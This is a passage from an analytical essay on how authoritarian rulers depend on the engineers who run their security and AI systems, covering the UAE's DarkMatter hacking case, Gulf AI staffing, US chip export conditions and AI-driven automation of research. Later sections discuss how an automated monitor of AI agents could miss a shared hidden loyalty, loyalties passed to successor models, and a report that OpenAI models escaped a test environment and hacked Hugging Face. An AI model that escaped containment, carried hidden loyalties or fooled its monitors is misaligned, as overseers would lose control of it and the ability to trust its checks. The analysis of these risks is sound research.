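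Sworn facts attached to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with three of the managers describe how the contract changed hands. From about 2009, an American company did the work under US government export approvals, the last of which barred the team from targeting Americans. Around the end of 2015, the UAE gave the contract to an Emirati competitor, which Reuters identified as DarkMatter.

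The new company did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired the American company's managers with higher pay. Their new group worked in the same building, at the same terminals, but without American approval. It broke into computers around the world, including some in the United States.

The UAE removed an American veto over what the team could do by paying its members more and changing the name of their employer. This supports the view that money can secure technical staff, at least for a few years, even if they don't believe in the regime. It also shows how easily another state offering more money might have hired them away.

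Pay secured Stroud's cooperation only until the work conflicted with her loyalty to her own country. She had accepted spying on other people, but she told Reuters that in 2017 she found the team was spying on Americans and began to ask questions. Her managers put her on leave and took her phones and passport. About two months later she was able to go home, where she spoke to the FBI.

In September 2021 the three managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000. The department called the deal the first of its kind, according to the Associated Press' *3 former U.S. officials charged in UAE hacking scheme* (2021). They also had to:

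- resign within 60 days from any work for Emirati security bodies, and never take such work again;
- tell the FBI whatever it asked about their work;
- give up their American and Emirati security clearances;
- accept no money from the UAE towards the fines without the department's consent.

Gericke had stopped being an American citizen in February 2017, but he still had to settle. The case must have made similar jobs less attractive to other Americans, and in 2022 Congress barred people leaving many intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months. But the American response was slow. The group worked without approval for almost four years, and the settlement came nearly two years after that. A ruler who needed hackers only to survive the next election or uprising might consider the eventual scandal acceptable.

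### Who builds the Gulf's AI

The companies G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia lead the Gulf monarchies' plans for AI. There seem to be no public figures on how many of their engineers are citizens, but foreigners and foreign companies hold many of the important positions.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of its ruling family. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, educated in the United States, and previously ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter. He reportedly gave up American citizenship to become an Emirati. Eric Xing, the president of Abu Dhabi's AI university, came from Carnegie Mellon University.

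This arrangement resembles Quinlivan's coup-proofed armies, with a relative at the top and outsiders recruited for their skill. But Tahnoon needs several foreign companies to build the system. G42's partners in Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that will need a gigawatt of power, are OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Humain is building a data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI and has announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

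### What a long visa buys

An AI engineer who expects to leave in two years may not bother to document his work or train a successor. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues more broadly that the Gulf's practice of short-term hiring suits construction better than knowledge industries, which need staff to stay. Gulf governments have responded with long-term permits, such as the UAE's Golden Visa and Saudi Arabia's Premium Residency, but the foundation says most foreign workers cannot meet the strict requirements.

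A Golden Visa lasts up to ten years and does not depend on one employer. An engineer who has one can quit without leaving the country, which strengthens his position against his company. But the state can still cancel the visa, so he may now need to please the ruler more than his manager. If he buys a house and puts his children in local schools, he also has more to lose by being deported.

Citizenship is a larger reward. In 2021 the UAE began to let rulers' courts and other senior bodies nominate foreign scientists, doctors and other specialists for citizenship, and those who receive it may keep their original nationality. The government can withdraw this citizenship. The offer gives a scientist a reason to stay, but he can still go home if he keeps his old passport. Someone who gives up his old citizenship, as Xiao reportedly did, depends much more on the ruler.

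### What Washington asks in return

In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy AI chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, most of which remain secret. American officials mainly feared that the technology would reach China. G42 had already promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its investments in Chinese companies. Humain had said it would not buy equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

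The UAE also reportedly removed Chinese personnel (Profit by Pakistan Today, *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms*, 2025). If so, American concerns affected whom an Emirati company could employ as well as what it could buy, and a Chinese engineer could have lost his job even if he was loyal to Abu Dhabi.

In July 2026 the US government relaxed its export rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. The agencies' approval does not cover state-owned companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight approved American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for only 270 days, and to stay approved after 6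 April 2027 they must become American companies or apply again.

If G42 took the first option, the national security adviser's AI company would be directly subject to American law. Its engineers might notice no difference in their daily work, but the ruler would find it harder to order them to do something Washington had forbidden.

A further American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use. A foreign supplier must therefore monitor who uses the ruler's machines.

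These conditions apply mainly to new chips, so Washington could not necessarily stop the ones already installed. But growth depends heavily on Nvidia, and *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how turmoil at the company threatened to complicate the Gulf's plans that November.

### Who left during the war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by striking American allies in the Gulf. By August Iran had launched nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE, which shot most of them down. The war had killed 41 people in the Gulf by then, according to Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026).

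Many foreigners tried to leave at once. Infobae's *Más de 1.000 empleados de Google quedaron varados en Dubái* (2026) cites a report that more than 1,000 Google employees were stranded in Dubai after a company event. Within about a week, the State Department estimated that 20,000 Americans had come home from the Middle East. Financial Express' *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily shut Dubai offices, dozens of Google employees stranded* reports that Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office and Amazon closed its corporate offices across the region, but their staff kept working remotely.

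Yet Dubai's population fell only slightly and briefly. The city lost 61,000 residents at the height of the attacks, a little over 1 percent. By July it had a record 4.73 million, according to Semafor's *Dubai population tops prewar peak, countering fears of expat exodus*. Christou (2026) reports in *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war* that the population had grown by 157,000 since the start of the year.

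These totals don't show who left and who replaced them. If a hundred AI researchers left and a hundred waiters arrived, the population count would stay the same, but the waiters could not do the researchers' work. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) also describes a sharp early fall in the number of new workers setting out for the region, so the recovery in Dubai may not have extended to every country or occupation.

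Interviews suggest that people stayed mainly because they had worse options elsewhere. A Syrian woman in Dubai accepted a pay cut because her parents depended on the money she sent home. La Gaceta's *Conflicto en Medio Oriente* describes Amro Husein, an Egyptian engineer who had lived in Kuwait for 12 years. He fled by road with his wife and daughters after a drone hit a nearby building, then returned four months later. His return shows he still wanted the job, but a system that needed him every week would have gone four months without him.

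The machines suffered more lasting damage. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another site in Bahrain. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon facilities in both countries were still offline in September. Engineers working from abroad could keep an undamaged site running, but they would have access to the ruler's systems while out of reach of his police.

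### Loyalty to another capital

Hiring foreigners makes the operators less likely to seize power, but makes it more likely that another government can stop the system. Suppose a ruler employs 100 foreign engineers and needs 80 to run the system. If 50 are American, the US government could stop it by ordering them home. He would be safer with 20 from each of five countries, because no single government could withdraw enough people to stop it. But if the United States required him to dismiss the 20 Chinese engineers before it would sell him chips, he would have exactly 80 left, and the next resignation would leave him short.

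Gulf governments have made little effort to turn their foreign staff into loyal subjects, and most of those staff have kept working. This is fairly strong evidence that a regime can rely on staff who don't believe in its right to rule. But these governments have worked hard on their reputation for safety and prosperity. Rao (2026), in *Iran strikes on Gulf countries dent safe-haven reputation*, reports that many Western expatriates sought to flee as soon as Iran's attacks damaged that reputation. A ruler who relies on foreign staff needs them to think his country is safe, even if he may not need their admiration.

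A Gulf ruler who relies on foreign engineers also has to keep their governments friendly. In 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Both countries have many reasons to invest, and much of the money may never arrive. But the UAE's pledge would be enough to pay 140,000 engineers $1 million a year each for ten years.

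## Whether AI that maintains AI would make the operators unnecessary

A ruler could also try to do without engineers, foreign or local, by having AI systems maintain his other AI systems. One system would write the software, another would find and repair faults, and a third would keep out intruders. If all of them were loyal only to him, he would have no engineers or security staff to pay, watch or persuade.

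Suppose 10,000 people run a ruler's machines, and each year AI halves the work left for people to do. He would need about 78 people after seven years and fewer than one after fourteen. But if 50 of the jobs can't be automated, he will still need 50 people however long he waits, so whether he can do without operators depends on what the last jobs are.

Anthropic has described two futures for AI companies. In one, The Decoder reports, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the other, AI systems design their own successors. Even then, Anthropic expects people to still do oversight and verification, according to Tom's Hardware. A ruler would have to do that work himself, give it to machines, or keep relying on the people who do it.

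### How much of the work AI does now

The best figures come from AI companies and cover research, not the running of a state. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and it means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached the highest level in any area Anthropic measured.

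OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

In November OpenAI published newer figures in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures show how often OpenAI's AI agents completed tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

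| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded alone 79 percent of the time. They did so only 25 percent of the time when writing code for software that a regime would use every day, the kind that runs finished models.

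These success rates are much too low for a ruler who wants to do without his engineers. If running a drone fleet for a month took 20 tasks and nobody was there to correct mistakes, agents that succeed at 79 percent of tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of getting through the month without a failure. A 99 percent success rate would raise that chance to 82 percent, and a 99.9 percent rate would raise it to 98 percent. Agents can often try again and many failures do no harm, so a real fleet might tolerate worse agents than this calculation suggests.

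People still supply most of the important ideas, although this may be changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the main training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its core ideas. Some of them said they had developed ideas for its November successor in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in the agents' success rates may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

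Both companies chose their own measures, and AI companies have an interest in seeming to make fast progress. Staff surveys are a particularly poor guide. In May, the research organisation METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size and how it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

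METR later spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, but that researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's review is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders cannot fully check it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

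Automation has not yet shrunk Anthropic's staff, which tripled in a year, but the share of junior people among its technical hires fell from 27 percent to 9 percent, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. A ruler whose agents worked like this would need fewer beginners and more experienced people. His remaining engineers could then become more expensive to keep loyal, because he would have fewer beginners who might later replace them.

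### What people would still have to do

Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and robots might eventually do most of the work of providing them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. It also says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Robots would break down, but other robots could repair them, so physical work may not need people forever.

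Chips are a harder problem because making the most advanced ones takes specialised companies in several countries. A ruler could stockpile them. If he needs 10,000 working chips and 5 percent fail each year, 5,000 spares would last ten years. By then, though, his enemies would probably have much better chips.

Somebody also has to hold the power to change what the systems do or whom they obey. The ruler could keep it himself while he is well. When Hafez al-Asad fell ill in 1983 and began to suspect his brother, he could still order loyal units into Damascus. But if a ruler were in a coma, machines that obeyed only him would either stop or keep following his old orders.

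A president could instruct the machines to obey his son if he himself became unfit to rule. But someone would have to decide when the father was unfit, and that person could do so too early. The machines could instead obey whoever held the presidency, so that control passed automatically to the next president. That would solve the problem of succession, but it would also give control of the machines to anyone who seized the presidency.

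Setting the systems' aims is difficult too. If a ruler tells them to prevent unrest, someone has to decide whether a large funeral counts as unrest. If 200 such questions came up each day and the ruler spent five minutes on each, he would need nearly 17 hours a day to answer them. If he had ministers answer them, he would depend on those ministers. If he let the machines decide, he would need a way to check that they were deciding as he wished.

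Forethought discusses a similar difficulty for democracies, where an AI system may have to act while authorities disagree about what is legal. A dictator can avoid that dispute by placing himself above the law, but his orders will still sometimes be vague or contradict earlier ones.

Together, these jobs could keep the number of operators well above zero. The illustration below uses eight invented but plausible functions.

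| Function | What might replace the people |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Robots that can repair one another |
| Replacing broken hardware | The same robots |
| Obtaining chips and parts | A stockpile, until it runs out or becomes obsolete |
| Guarding the buildings | Armed machines |
| Holding the access keys | The ruler, while he is well |
| Setting the systems' aims | The ruler, if there are few decisions to make |
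| Checking that the systems follow them | Other AI systems, if he can trust them |
| Shutting the systems down in an emergency | The ruler or an automatic switch |

Suppose each function needs people day and night, in three shifts. The ruler also wants two trusted people on every shift, so that nobody is ever alone with the controls:

8 functions × 3 shifts × 2 people = 48 people

This assumes that nobody takes a day off. If each person works 40 of the week's 168 hours, he needs 4.2 crews instead of three, and the total rises to about 67. The estimate also assumes one site. If he has ten data centres, and each needs its own people for power, hardware and guarding, the total with three shifts is 210. He could save money by using a single site, but he might not want to, given the drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

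The ruler would need far fewer people, only 18, if robots took over the work with power, hardware and guarding, and he held the keys and set the aims himself. Those 18 would obtain the parts, check the systems and stand ready to shut them down. Putting one person on each shift instead of two would halve the number, but that person could then act without a witness.

Getting from 18 to zero is mainly a matter of trust. A ruler can check whether a robot has replaced a broken fan by looking at the fan, but he can't check by looking whether a system will still obey him during a coup.

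### Trusting whoever checked the machines

A ruler who can't inspect his systems has to trust the people who built them or the people who checked them. If he has the checkers checked, he has to trust whoever does that. Using a machine to do the checking doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to trust the people who built the machine.

Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents shows how few people a largely automated checking system might need. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor examined every action before the agents could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person, according to Mint. Ten people could read each week's cases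 even if each case took a full working day.

However, those ten people mostly see what the monitor passes on. If the agents and the monitor shared a hidden loyalty to someone else, the ten could read every case carefully and find nothing wrong. A ruler with such a system would therefore need to trust whoever built the monitor, even if they had left years ago.

Forethought warns that AI systems could also pass hidden loyalties to their successors if each generation helps build the next. Checking only the newest system may come too late, because the systems that built it were already disloyal. Outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the developer they are inspecting, or too little access to find hidden loyalties. But Forethought expects detection methods to improve, so it does not claim that developers could always hide these loyalties.

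Checking can still be useful even though each step requires trusting another person. Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty, an honest inspector would find it 80 percent of the time, and any inspector has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest and saying nothing.

| Number of inspectors | Chance that the ruler relies on a disloyal system |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 1.2% |
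| Two | 0.3% |
| Three | 0.07% |

Each extra inspector reduces the risk by about three-quarters, even though the ruler can't be sure of any of them. This holds only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If they all use the same tools, and those tools cannot detect 15 percent of hidden loyalties, the risk will never fall below 0.75 percent however many inspectors he hires. He would do better to hire inspectors who use different methods and come from different organisations.

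Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. A dictator could copy this to make sure he could safely use fewer people, but he would have to bring in more people to do it, and each would learn enough about his systems to be dangerous. Foreign evaluators might report what they found to their own governments.

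The ruler might prefer to buy AI from two unrelated suppliers and have each system inspect the other. A hidden loyalty in one would then have to escape detection by a system whose makers had no part in creating it. But when the systems disagreed, someone would have to decide which was right. If the ruler could not judge for himself, he would again depend on an expert.

### Why dependence may peak just before it ends

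The engineers who automate a regime are likely to be most powerful shortly before they finish. By then the ruler has dismissed many of the soldiers and officials who might have protected him from the engineers, but he does not yet have machines that could replace the engineers. The engineers also know more than anyone else about what determines whose orders those machines follow.

Engineers also have little reason to trust the ruler's promises. An engineer who expects to lose their job soon gives less weight to future pay, which makes a rival's immediate offer more attractive. The table uses the earlier example of a ruler who needs 100 supporters, has 10,000 qualified people to choose from and receives $1 billion a year. It assumes that a rival would also finish the automation, so an engineer who changed sides would be just as likely to lose their job.

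| Chance each year that machines replace the supporters | Total pay as a share of revenue | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $1.0 million |
| 10% | 19% | $1.9 million |
| 30% | 37% | $3.7 million |
| 50% | 55% | $5.5 million |
| 100% | 100% | $10.0 million |

In the last row, everyone knows this is the final year. Future wages no longer help keep the engineers loyal, so the ruler has to immediately match everything a rival could offer them. He could still threaten them with prison, which the calculation leaves out, but he would need guards or finished machines to carry out the threat.

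A promised pension might reassure only some of the engineers. If the first 50 to leave are paid on time, the next 50 have some reason to expect the same. But the last group can't rely on this, because once they have gone the ruler will have no engineers left to reassure. The group before them may work this out as well. Once the machines obey only him, no court or strike could force him to pay anyone.

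The ruler would gain most from shaping the engineers' beliefs just before AI could replace them. He could offer them much less for their loyalty if they believed that he would always need them, or that he was grateful enough to look after them. But they could see how close the machines were to replacing them, and dividing the project among several teams would not hide this from whoever put the parts together.

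Engineers who did not believe the ruler might work slowly, keep poor records or, most dangerously, secretly make the system loyal to themselves. His plan to stop depending on his engineers could therefore make them less loyal just when he was least able to replace them.

The period in which a regime still needs its operators might be short. OpenAI's staff organised in about three days in 2023, so even six months would give engineers plenty of time to act together if they could talk freely. But a ruler who controlled their communications might get through six months more easily than ten years. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further AI progress over the following 12 months, though METR was not confident about this. Progress at AI companies doesn't show how quickly a government could automate its own army.

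The ruler's dependence on engineers could also peak more than once. If foreign enemies developed better drones, he would need better software, which would have to be checked. He could do without engineers only if his present machines could build their successors and he could trust them to pass on their loyalty unchanged. If he had to bring people back to check each new generation, he would depend on them again each time. They might also have lost skill from having so little work in between.

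### Whether obedience is good enough

*Algorithmic A-Legality* objects that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty. The objection is partly practical, because the police can't simply arrest a misbehaving AI agent, which might copy itself or move to a computer in another country.

If the ruler can't reward or punish machines, his rivals can't bribe or threaten them either. Both sides would instead compete for the people who can change the machines' instructions, and for ways to break into the machines.

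The best reply to *Algorithmic A-Legality* is that machines need only obey more reliably than humans do. In the count of bloody crackdowns that Guriev and Treisman cite, some of the security forces defected in about 17 percent of cases. If machines failed a ruler in 5 percent of such crises, he would have good reason to prefer them.

A ruler would find it difficult to know that the machines were this reliable. A machine force with a 17 percent chance of failing in each crisis would still have just over a 5 percent chance of getting through 16 crises without a failure. He would need 17 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent and be reasonably confident that the force was better than people, and few rulers face that many serious uprisings.

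Rehearsals are easier to arrange. After n rehearsals without a failure, statisticians can say with about 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in conditions like those of the rehearsals is below:

3/n

Three thousand successful rehearsals would put the failure rate below one in a thousand, but only if the real crisis resembles the rehearsals. A system with a hidden loyalty to someone else could obey the ruler in every rehearsal and still turn against him when that person gives the order. More rehearsals of the same kind would not reduce this risk, even though they would make the ruler more confident.

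AI systems can also exceed their instructions even if nobody has given them a hidden loyalty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

Machines that share software may also all fail at once, so a low average failure rate is less reassuring than it looks. By contrast, soldiers usually disobey one unit at a time, which gives a ruler a chance to send another unit.

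A ruler could protect himself against machine failure by keeping some human guards in reserve. Suppose the machines would fail in 2 percent of crises and the guards in 17 percent, and that the two fail independently. Both would fail in only about 0.3 percent of crises. But the guards could also overthrow him, which is the guardianship dilemma again. If they would do so in more than about 1.7 percent of crises, he would be safer without them, so whether he should keep any guards would depend on how loyal he could make them.
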